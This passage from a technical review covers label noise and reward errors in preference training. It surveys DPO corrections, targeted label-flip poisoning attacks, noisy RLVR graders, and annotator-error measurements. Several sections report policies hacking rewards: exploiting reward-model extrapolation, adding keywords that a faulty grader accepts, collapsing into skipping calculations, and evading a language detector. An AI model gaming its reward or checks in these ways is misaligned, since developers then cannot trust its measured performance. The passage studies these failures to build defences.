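(1 − 2εᵢ)p / [(1 − 2εᵢ)p + εᵢ],

where p is the model's probability for the labelled preference. If p = 0.5, a pair with εᵢ = 0 has a pull of 0.5 towards the labelled response. At εᵢ = 0.5 the pull is zero, and at εᵢ = 0.9 it is −0.4, so the model trains towards the other response. This lets FA-DPO use a label it considers wrong instead of merely ignoring it.

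The ranking accuracies for Pythia-1B, a small open model, on UltraFeedback were:

| Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| cDPO | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| rDPO | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| ROPO | 70.8% | 64.9% | 58.9% | 55.2% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

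With 40% of labels flipped, FA-DPO was still at 70.8%, while the other methods were close to the 50% expected from guessing. Larger models also did better with FA-DPO than with DPO. At the same flip rate, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.9% with FA-DPO and 65.0% with DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 78.5% and 62.1%.

DPO's results closely resemble those of a model that has learned the flipping rule as if it were a preference. Suppose such a model ranks pairs outside the affected region as accurately as DPO does without flips, and ranks pairs inside it backwards just as reliably. At 40% flips, its accuracy on UltraFeedback would be 0.6 × 68.2% + 0.4 × 31.8% = 53.6%, compared with the 51.9% observed for DPO. On a second dataset, HH_Golden, the same calculation gives 59.8%, compared with an observed 58.6%. The estimates are within five points of the observed accuracies at every flip rate on both datasets.

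ROPO's loss, which is mostly a sigmoid loss, did little better than DPO at flip rates of 20% and 30%, although it had beaten DPO at every rate of random flips in the experiment by Nishimori and colleagues. The two experiments differ in their models and measures, but we would expect this contrast from the theory, because a symmetric loss protects against flips that occur at the same rate for all pairs, and the flips here are concentrated on certain kinds of pair.

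FA-DPO had a large advantage because the deliberate flips and its estimates of them both came from logistic formulas on the same kinds of feature. In a harder test, Xu and colleagues let the estimator see only the lengths of the responses, and its estimates still followed the true flip probabilities closely. Real annotators may make errors that depend on features the estimator lacks, such as whether an answer agrees with the user.

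The method must also distinguish regions where labels were flipped from regions where people actually have the opposite preference, since both produce the same labels. It relies on what the language model learns from the rest of the data early in training. In a test on HH_Golden with 20% flips, fitting the flip formula in a warm-up phase gave accuracies between 96.8% and 98.6%. Without the warm-up, accuracies were between 77.0% and 85.0%, about the same as DPO's 83.5%. The proof that the estimated flip formula converges to the right one also assumes that the language model already predicts the true preferences.

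The results without deliberately flipped labels are closer to ordinary use. FA-DPO was 2.3 points more accurate than the next best method, but its win rate on UltraFeedback was 66.9%, compared with 67.0% for DPO. These results are not an exact baseline for the others because the training set also included the pairs with nearly equal quality scores, which Xu and colleagues removed before flipping labels.

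### Accuracy and win rate can move apart

In the same experiments, a loss of ranking accuracy often did not bring a similar loss in the quality of the model's own answers, at least as another model judged them. For Pythia-1B, the judge was DeepSeek-V3, which compared the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. DPO's results were:

| Flips | UltraFeedback accuracy | UltraFeedback win rate | HH_Golden accuracy | HH_Golden win rate |
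|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 67.0% | 98.9% | 87.0% |
| 10% | 61.8% | 60.1% | 93.5% | 34.1% |
| 20% | 58.6% | 56.4% | 83.5% | 30.0% |
| 30% | 55.4% | 64.7% | 73.3% | 21.1% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 64.4% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On UltraFeedback, the model trained with 40% of labels flipped was barely better than chance at distinguishing the better response from the worse one, yet its answers still won 64.4% of comparisons with the starting model's answers. On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of labels reduced accuracy by only 5.4 points but lowered the win rate from 87.0% to 34.1%, so preference training had made the answers worse than the starting model's.

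Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse on HH_Golden to overfitting, because its chosen and rejected responses come from clearly different distributions. A few reversed pairs could then teach the model to write in the rejected style. The stable win rate on UltraFeedback is harder to explain. DPO may have moved the model towards something both responses in a pair share, or towards a style that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. Judging the answers for factual accuracy and comparing their lengths would help distinguish these explanations.

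Held-out accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much label errors harm a policy, even when the policy is trained only with DPO on a fixed dataset. A single win rate is also unreliable. With FA-DPO on HH_Golden, held-out accuracy and win rate both stayed fairly high, with a win rate of 78.6% at 40% flips. FA-DPO's correction therefore improved the answers in the case where uncorrected training did the most harm.

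### Flips chosen by an attacker

An attacker who can alter a dataset will flip the labels that do the most damage. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) compared several versions of DPO under random and deliberate flips. They used 160,000 comparisons of Reddit answers and a policy whose scores are weighted sums of 384 fixed text features. They flipped 30% of the labels in each attack, a rate they describe as a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks.

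The measure is the KL divergence from the policy that ordinary DPO learns on the unaltered labels, calculated over lists of 100 candidate answers per prompt. Zero means that the training recovered the same policy. The results were:

| Method | No flips | Random flips | Pairs with the largest feature differences | Targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, given the true flip rate | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
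| Dr. DPO | About 0 | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| DPO with a penalty on distance from the reference | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trimming with the same penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

The targeted flips were chosen to move the policy away from the reference in the direction opposite to clean training. Backward correction gave the best result under random flips but the worst under this attack, even though it used the correct flip rate both times.

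A short calculation explains the reversal. For this type of policy, flipping a pair under ordinary DPO changes its contribution to the gradient by β times the feature difference between the two responses, whatever the current weights are. This holds because the pull in the right direction before the flip, σ(−z), and the pull in the wrong direction after it, σ(z), always add up to 1. With rDPO, the constant pull ε/(1 − 2ε) also changes direction, so the total change is

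1 + 2ε/(1 − 2ε) = 1/(1 − 2ε)

times as large. At ε = 0.3, each flip has 2.5 times the effect that it has under DPO. When flips are random, the extra pull on the many correct labels cancels this effect on average. An attacker can choose pairs whose feature differences all point in a harmful direction, and the correct labels then do not cancel it.

The result for Dr. DPO is also evidence about bounded losses, although Yang and colleagues do not present it that way. Dr. DPO gives less weight to pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. With the setting in this experiment, its objective is minus the logarithm of the average of σ(z), so minimising it is the same as minimising the average of 1 − σ(z), which is the sigmoid loss. This loss is both bounded and symmetric, yet under the targeted attack the policy trained with it ended up about as far from the clean policy as the one trained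 with backward correction.

The bound limits how much one flipped label can add to the loss, but the attacker controlled 48,000 labels. Once the model begins to fit them, the sigmoid loss gives less weight to correct labels that contradict the model, as it would to mislabeled ones. The sigmoid loss did worse than DPO under random flips. This does not contradict the theorem for symmetric losses, because the theorem is about which reward function has the lowest sigmoid loss, while this test measures how closely the policy's probabilities match those from logistic training.

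Yang and colleagues propose trimming as a defence. It removes the pairs whose features differ most, because flipping them would change the gradient most. It does not try to identify which labels are wrong. This works well when the attacker chooses exactly those pairs. But in the targeted attack, trimming removed only 42% of the flipped pairs and did slightly worse than DPO.

A penalty on distance from the reference gave much more protection there, lowering DPO's divergence from 0.289 to 0.130. Adding trimming lowered it only a little further, to 0.118. The penalty also keeps the policy from moving as far as clean training would take it, even when nobody has tampered with the data. This effect is stronger in WDPO, which was designed for preferences that differ between groups of people. Its divergence was about 0.1 in all four cases, so the attack hardly affected it, but it did not recover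 the clean policy even without an attack.

The calculation shows that correcting for a known flip rate is risky when the flips depend on what the responses contain, because the rate alone is then not enough. However, distance from the clean DPO policy doesn't measure answer quality, and large language models are far more complicated than a weighted sum of fixed features.

### Leaving out labels that disagree with similar examples

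The optimal-transport paper, published in 2026, takes another approach to errors that depend on content. Its method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model on ratings of single responses instead of comparisons. It matches the rated responses in the dataset with the reward model's predictions. The penalty for a match is the squared distance between the two texts' embeddings, which are numerical summaries of their meaning, plus the loss between the recorded and predicted ratings. Training then adjusts the reward model to lower the total penalty.

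If every rating must be matched, the reward model still has to fit the wrong ones. SelectiveRM therefore matches only a fraction κ of the data and leaves out the cases that match worst, which tend to be ratings that conflict with those of similar responses. In an artificial example, lowering κ to 0.6 left out all the wrong ratings. To choose κ, the developer needs a reasonable estimate of the share of correct ratings, much as the loss corrections need the flip rate.

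The paper's theorem for full matching gives a meaningful guarantee only if the loss is bounded. Under the theorem, the average loss on the true ratings is at most the matching cost plus the average of ρ(x)·Δ, where ρ(x) is the probability of a wrong rating for response x and Δ is the largest possible loss. If 40% of ratings are wrong and Δ is 1, the second term is 0.4.

The theorem also requires the loss to satisfy the triangle inequality: the loss between two ratings cannot exceed the sum of their losses to a third. The absolute difference between ratings on a fixed scale meets both conditions. Squared error, which the paper gives as a typical training loss, violates the triangle inequality. The squared difference between 0 and 2 is 4, but the squared differences between 0 and 1 and between 1 and 2 add up to only 2.

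Leaving out ratings can lower the error term, but the guarantee then covers only the responses that remain. A reward model could satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong about the kinds of response that SelectiveRM removed.

The paper reports that SelectiveRM outperforms earlier methods on several benchmarks. The method seems most likely to work when wrong ratings are scattered among correct ones, even if they are more frequent on difficult prompts. If annotators consistently overrate padded answers, however, the inflated ratings of similar answers agree with each other, so SelectiveRM has no basis for excluding them.

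## Experiments that train a policy on an erroneous reward

To observe reward hacking directly, researchers have to track both the reward the policy trains on and the reward the developer intended. Human judgments cost too much to collect at every stage of training, so researchers replace the intended reward with something they can compute. Studies of preference models usually use a larger reward model in place of human annotators. Studies of mathematics and programming use an exact check of the answer and then add errors to it.

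### A large reward model in place of the annotators

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a "gold" reward model with 8 billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 30,000 examples and trained three smaller reward models, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, on those labels. They then trained a language model, Alpaca-7B, on each smaller model's scores.

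With most standard training methods, the learned reward rose but the gold reward eventually fell. The gold model produced the labels, so annotator error cannot explain the decline. The small models were unreliable on unfamiliar text. Dai and colleagues compared familiar responses, which used only token choices found in the reward model's training data, with unfamiliar responses, which included other choices. The learned reward agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs of familiar responses but only 58.1% of pairs of unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on.

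One method in the comparison keeps the learned reward below a threshold. The learned reward stayed near the threshold as designed, but the gold reward kept changing. A policy can replace good responses with bad ones that have the same learned reward, so capping the learned reward does not keep the intended reward from changing.

Dai and colleagues' method assigns the lowest possible value to any token that the reward model's training data do not support. The gold reward kept rising with this method for all three reward models, even at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty had failed. The method protects against extrapolation, but they assume that the reward model has learned the preferences well. If annotators overrate padded answers, the training data contain plenty of padding, so the method would not discourage it.

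Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, change the reward model instead. They attribute hacking partly to noisy labels and partly to biases towards length or style. Their model builds each score from non-negative factors and pushes most of these factors towards zero, so that fewer irrelevant features can contribute. They report that this substantially reduces hacking. The resulting reward is never below zero but has no upper limit. The lower limit is unlikely to explain the improvement, because only differences between rewards matter.

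Both studies fit preferences with the logistic loss and change other parts of the method, so neither tests a bounded loss. A direct test would corrupt a known share of the labels, vary only the reward model's loss, train the same policy on each resulting reward, and track the gold reward during training.

### Correcting a noisy grader

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a policy on mathematics or programming problems, using a grader's verdict of 1 or 0 as the reward. It suits experiments on reward errors because researchers can corrupt the verdicts at a chosen rate and still know the correct ones.

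Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and gives each one an advantage,

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where r is the answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* adapts backward and forward correction to this kind of training. In its main experiment, the grader accepts 10% of incorrect answers (false positives) and rejects 20% of correct ones (false negatives), the same rates as in the earlier example of a noisy grader. For rewards of 1 and 0, backward correction replaces the verdict r with (r − 0.1)/0.7.

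The paper's forward correction weights each answer's contribution to the update by the false-negative rate, 0.2, if the grader accepts it and by that rate minus 1, −0.8, if the grader rejects it. The average weight is zero for correct answers and −0.7 for incorrect ones. The update therefore makes incorrect answers less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities add up to 1. The method doesn't need the false-positive rate, and it avoids dividing by a number that becomes small when the grader is poor.

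Both corrections multiply the verdict by a positive number and add a constant. Adding the same constant to every answer's reward has no effect on the average update, and the multiplier changes only its size. So if errors are random, the average update from uncorrected verdicts already has the right direction, with 0.7 times the size it would have without errors. The corrections can still affect the noise in each update, the balance between the reward and the KL penalty, and how often GRPO's limit on large updates takes effect.

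Group normalisation cancels even these effects if the correction is applied first. Subtracting the mean removes the constant, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the multiplier. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, the raw verdicts and the backward-corrected rewards both give advantages of 1.73 for accepted answers and −0.58 for rejected ones. The paper therefore does not divide by the group's standard deviation. Its backward version subtracts the average corrected reward of the other answers in the group, and its forward version passes the weights directly to the update.

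The corrected runs differ from ordinary GRPO in their normalisation as well as in their use of the error rates, so part of any gain may come from the change in normalisation. Consistent with this, the accuracy of forward correction hardly changed when the supplied false-negative rate was anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3, although the true rate was 0.2. Backward correction did worse when the supplied rates were too high, which makes its divisor smaller and its updates noisier.

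The gains were large in one experiment with injected errors. The grader accepted 20% of incorrect answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Average accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six mathematics benchmarks was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20.3% |
| Noisy verdicts, uncorrected | 17.6% |
| Backward correction | 31.2% |
| Forward correction | 31.9% |

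Uncorrected errors could also damage skills that the training did not target. After Llama-3.2-3B trained on mathematics with noisy verdicts, its accuracy on school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%. With either correction, accuracy stayed at about 74%.

The benefit was smaller with naturally occurring errors. On 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none, while a language model judge wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the judge's verdicts reduced its average accuracy from 12.6% to 8.7%, whereas training on the checker's raised it to 15.9%. The researchers then had a small language model recheck about a tenth of the checker's rejections, used the results to estimate the false-negative rate, and applied forward correction. Across four models, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared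 with using the checker alone.

Both corrections assume random errors. When the grader favours a style the model can adopt, the average update contains an extra term that neither correction removes.

### One number for random errors

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, study whether random grader errors only slow learning or also change where it ends. In their analysis the outcome depends on

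J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate,

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect grader has J = 1, a grader whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has J = 0, and a grader that accepts incorrect answers more often than correct ones has a negative J. The 10% and 20% error rates above give J = 0.7. If both rates equal ε, then J = 1 − 2ε, the factor by which label flips shrink the differences between symmetric losses.

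Let p be the probability that the model answers a question incorrectly, and let s be the standard deviation of the grader's verdicts. After group normalisation, the average advantage of correct answers is J/s higher than that of incorrect ones. In the simplest version of the model, with one type of correct answer and one type of incorrect answer, p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η(J/s)p²(1 − p)²,

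where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p eventually falls to zero however noisy the grader is. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, p rises to 1. A model that never answers correctly stays at p = 1.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative, but the noisy runs did not reach the accuracy of the clean one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the clean result as 20.8%. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

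The formula may explain why the type of error matters even when J is the same. A grader that rejects half of all correct answers (false negatives) and one that accepts half of all incorrect answers (false positives) both have J = 0.5. When 80% of the model's answers are incorrect, the advantage gap J/s is 1.7 with the false negatives and 1.0 with the false positives. When only 10% are incorrect, the gaps are 1.0 and 2.3. False positives therefore slow learning more than false negatives at the start, and the reverse is true near the end. The programming model remained in the early stage.

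Longer training may not remove the remaining difference, because the prediction that p reaches zero assumes no KL penalty. Gupta and Joshi point out that with a penalty, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J.

Training can also fail in practice when J is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for some of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, when they reversed 40% of the rewards, compared with 75.9% when they reversed none. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%, which corresponds to J = 0.4. In the experiment with format-dependent errors, J was at least 0.35 for every format, but uncorrected training still made the model worse.

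### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

A fixed J describes a grader whose error rates stay the same throughout training. When errors depend on the content of the answer, the policy can change the rates by changing how it answers. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this with sums of several decimal numbers, for which a program can check every answer exactly. They trained two models for 500 steps with different grader errors and measured accuracy on 500 new questions:

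| Grader error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts a random 50% of incorrect answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a harmless keyword | 64.3% | 54.3% |
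| Accepts any answer containing a harmful keyword | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, though OLMo still ended 13.5 points lower when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. OLMo had nearly mastered the task, so it is plausible that false negatives harmed it more than false positives, as the formula for J predicts at that stage. For Qwen, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

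When the grader accepted near misses, accuracy rose at first and then plateaued. By about step 50, the grader was approving almost every incorrect answer. All answers to a question then had the same reward, so their advantages were zero and the policy had nothing left to learn from. The harmless keyword produced a similar plateau. OLMo and Qwen mostly reasoned as before and added the keyword.

The harmful keyword did much more damage because it usually appears in a different kind of answer. The models adopted that way of answering, skipped the calculation and gave an arbitrary number. The grader always accepted correct answers, so its false-negative rate was zero and J could not fall below zero, which means the formula for J cannot predict the collapse. The formula treats all incorrect answers alike, but here an incorrect answer with the keyword received the same reward as a correct one and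 was easier to produce.

Egashira and colleagues then looked for a way to predict which triggers cause a collapse. They chose about 60 short phrases, each of which appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, and ran a separate training for each phrase with a grader that accepted any answer containing it. For every phrase they calculated the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that answers with the phrase would have under a perfect grader. It is positive if those answers tend to be better than the others. Four of the runs with OLMo illustrate the pattern:

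| Answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Phrases that accompanied bad answers caused a collapse if they were common, but rare ones tended to disappear during training before they could do harm. Phrases that accompanied good answers became more common as those answers did, and led to a plateau.

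The error rate before training did not predict these outcomes well. In the first row, the grader initially accepted roughly 13% of incorrect answers, so J was about 0.87, yet the model lost almost all its accuracy. With random errors and a J of only 0.5, OLMo reached at least 80%. Egashira and colleagues also tested a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right value. It made fewer errors than the grader that accepted them on both sides, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. Errors on one side probably push the model towards consistent over- or underestimates.

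False negatives were less dangerous because the policy could learn to avoid them. One grader rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo found a way to mislead the language detector, and both learned the task late in training. The policy cannot avoid false negatives if the grader rejects all answers to some kind of question, so it learns nothing about those questions.

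The results also depended on how reliably the trigger worked. When the harmful keyword led to approval only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the keyword.

Using an accurate grader on every tenth step mostly restored learning in the plateau cases, but preventing the collapse required using it on every second step. The models generally kept using the trigger, so the faulty grader approved everything and provided no signal. Learning was then guided by the steps that used the accurate grader.

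These experiments also test whether a limited reward range prevents hacking. Every reward was 0 or 1, and group normalisation limits the advantage to at most √(K − 1) for K answers to a question, or 1.7 for the groups of four used here. Accuracy still fell to 0.6%, because the harmful keyword only had to receive the same reward as a correct answer.

Some systematic errors do little harm because the policy can't exploit them. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which incomplete program tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy on new problems, and the undeserved rewards did not become more common over 800 steps.

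### Answer keys that copy the model's mistakes

Even a grader that works perfectly will misjudge answers if its answer key is wrong. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) started from a mathematics dataset whose answers were all supposed to be incorrect ones produced by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Earlier work had trained the same model on these answers with surprisingly good results. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers were correct and removed them, leaving 12,769 problems.

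Accuracy on MATH-500 was 9.0 points lower after training on the remaining wrong answers than after training on the correct ones. It was about the same as when the model was rewarded only for presenting its answer in the required format. The model's average training reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong answers as with the correct ones, because it already tended to give those wrong answers. Its responses also became shorter.

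They then mixed correct and wrong keys in equal parts and tried five alternatives to GRPO, including forward correction with the true error rates. None was consistently better than GRPO, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with a correct key.

Forward correction could hardly have succeeded here, because even exact error rates do not identify which questions have a wrong key. On a question with a wrong key, the grader rejects every correct answer. If 40% of the model's incorrect answers match the key, J for that question is 1 − 0.4 − 1 = −0.4, while J is 1 for a question with a correct key. The correction shifts all verdicts by the same constant, so an accepted answer still counts for more than a rejected one on every question.

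Zhu and Kang found similar harm from real human errors. They checked 600 examples from a public dataset for translating questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points over training on the originals. Training on the originals with forward correction gave accuracy 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than training on the corrected examples, and for one model it did much worse than training on the originals without forward correction.

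These findings seem to contradict Lv and colleagues, whose model tolerated reversed rewards on 40% of questions. Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the type of error. Reversing the rewards for a question rewards all its incorrect answers, which may have little in common, whereas a copied mistake rewards one answer that the model already tends to give. The measured drops are not far apart. Reversing the rewards lowered the score by 3.8 points, while in Zhu and Kang's experiments the average drop across several benchmarks grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 points with 100%.

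The choice of model also makes a bad reward look less harmful than it may be. According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One suggested explanation is that the benchmark was in the Qwen model's training data. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, the model could complete the rest for more than half of the problems. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model.

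### From graders to preference models

Random annotator errors shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, so GRPO's normalisation removes only part of the distortion. It would remove all of it if the errors shrank every gap by the same factor.

For the same reason, normalisation does not cancel a limit on the reward's range. Suppose four responses have learned rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 10. Their normalised advantages are −0.82, −0.57, −0.32 and 1.70, so training strengthens only the last response. If the developer first subtracts a reference score of 1 and passes the rewards through σ, the advantages become −1.31, −0.46, 0.39 and 1.38. Training now also strengthens the third response, though less than the last, and the differences among the first three are larger.

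The mild effects of random grader errors may not carry over fully to reward models trained on preference labels. A noisy grader makes a fresh error each time, so its errors average out over many answers. A reward model gives the same text the same score every time, so if it has memorised some flipped labels, the resulting errors persist and the policy can learn to exploit them, even though the annotators' mistakes were random.

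Systematic errors could be more persistent in preference models than in graders. A grader's reward is capped at 1, so a keyword adds nothing to an answer that is already correct. A reward model with a length bias typically adds its bonus to good and bad responses alike, so the policy still has an incentive to write more, however good its responses become. Long answers and agreeable answers are also common before training, so the policy doesn't need to discover these features by chance. The results on conditional advantage suggest that in that case the harm depends on whether the feature normally accompanies good responses.

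Two studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey come closer to the preference setting. One planted eight biases in language-model judges that score open-ended responses. Policies exploited six of the biases after 68 to 478 training steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. The other study trained policies on preferences with errors that depended on features of the behaviour. In some settings, these errors significantly worsened the performance of a leading noise-resistant method, and a method with no explicit treatment of noise often did better there.

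## Measurements of annotators' errors

Forward and backward correction need a known flip rate, and symmetric losses need the flip rate to be the same for every pair and below one half. Published estimates of the flip rate in real preference data range from 1% to 60%. Much of the spread arises because some researchers compare the labels with a classifier's prediction, some with another person's choice, and some with a known reward.

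### Estimates from 1% to 60%

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* applies Cleanlab, an open-source tool, to five public datasets. Cleanlab flags an example when a classifier that did not train on it confidently predicts a different label.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Humans and a language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
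| HelpSteer | Humans | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Humans | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | Humans | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A label is flagged when the classifier disagrees with it. The label may be wrong, but the classifier may also be weak, or the two responses may be nearly equal. The 321,600 HH-RLHF examples are exactly twice the 160,800 comparisons in the dataset's training set, so the analysis probably treated each response as a separate example, either preferred or rejected. Whether a mediocre response was preferred depends on the response it was compared with, which the classifier would not have seen. Many of the flagged labels could therefore be correct.

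A low flag rate does not prove that the labels are good either, because a classifier can learn a consistent mistake. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that people found only by manual inspection, months after the dataset's release. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. The 6.1% may be for a corrected version of the dataset, but in either case, labels from a single language model would be easier to predict than those of many different people.

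In robot control, researchers can compare human preferences with a known reward. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) does this for two datasets from a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen, and finds that 60% and 55% of the human preferences contradict the reward. Careless clicking would push the rate towards 50% but not beyond it, so the annotators were probably judging by something other than the programmed reward. If that reward is the intended one, a model trained with a symmetric loss would learn the wrong order for many pairs.

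For backward-corrected DPO, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that flip rates between 5% and 20% cover most real annotation noise. Of the seven figures above, only UltraFeedback's falls in that range.

### A disputed label need not be wrong

Wu asked 50 people recruited online to choose between responses from HH-RLHF. Their choices matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time. The dataset's researchers agreed with its annotators 63% of the time.

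Two annotators can disagree 44% of the time without either making a mistake. If each independently prefers the same response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 56.1% when p = 0.675. Agreement would be the same if everyone had an identical, certain preference and 32.5% of labels were random flips. A developer who corrected for a 32.5% flip rate would be right in the second case, but in the first would turn a mild preference of 0.675 into certainty.

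When the same person judges a pair twice, differences in taste between people can't explain a change in the answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants judged 75 pairs of responses again in a second session and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. This rate was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The sample is too small to establish that difference, though the Bradley–Terry model also predicts less stable choices on close pairs. Participants could answer "about the same", so some of the changes may not be full reversals.

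If each person has a fixed preference and makes independent errors at rate ε, their two answers match with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so a 68% match rate implies ε = 0.2. But the match rate would also be 68% if people made no errors and their choices varied as the Bradley–Terry model describes, with a 0.8 chance of picking their favourite each time.

An average error rate also doesn't show which pairs the errors affect. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels of the pairs with the smallest reward margins nearly destroyed the learned signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left it mostly intact. Such damage is hard to detect from held-out accuracy, which fell by only 0.9 percentage points in one of the models when a random 10% of labels were reversed.

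### Preferences for agreement, length and formatting

The largest recent measurement of a directional preference concerns agreement with the user. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade responses on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and to classify whether the user's claims were valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed with the user more than the rejected one did, minus the share in which it agreed less.

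| Dataset | Agreed more | Equal | Agreed less | Gap | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Annotators preferred the more agreeable response in 59% of non-tied comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.36. A policy trained on this gap at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the more agreeable response by about 35.

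Much of this preference is legitimate, since a good answer should agree with a valid claim. Only Chatbot Arena has a large gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims. The gap is larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 vs. 7.8 points) but smaller in HH-RLHF (2.9 vs. 12.5).

Annotators' roles differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena collects votes from real users, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers imagined that they had written the requests, and Community Alignment samples people in five countries to study diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles affect what annotators reward, so a noise model estimated on one dataset may not fit another.

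Length is hard to separate from quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) uses answers that its researchers generated at different levels of quality. Annotators preferred the better answer 66.9% of the time, but it was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, the researchers regenerated the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the original annotators made 300 new judgments. The results are compatible with annotators responding more to which answer is longer than to the size of the difference. But longer answers may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating an answer can change its quality as well as its length.

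In the multilingual part of *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a human-annotated dataset, preferred and rejected responses also differed in formatting, by 76.5% in their number of bold markers and by 6.9% in list items. A policy trained on the reward model from the English part wrote longer answers, and the researchers suspect this is because the data favor longer responses. Some annotators may want explanations that suit beginners, which would be a real preference and not an error.

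A reward model can also favour longer responses without learning this preference from annotators. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed at random. Such randomised labels contain no information about which response people preferred, so the stronger correlation must have come from the model or its training.

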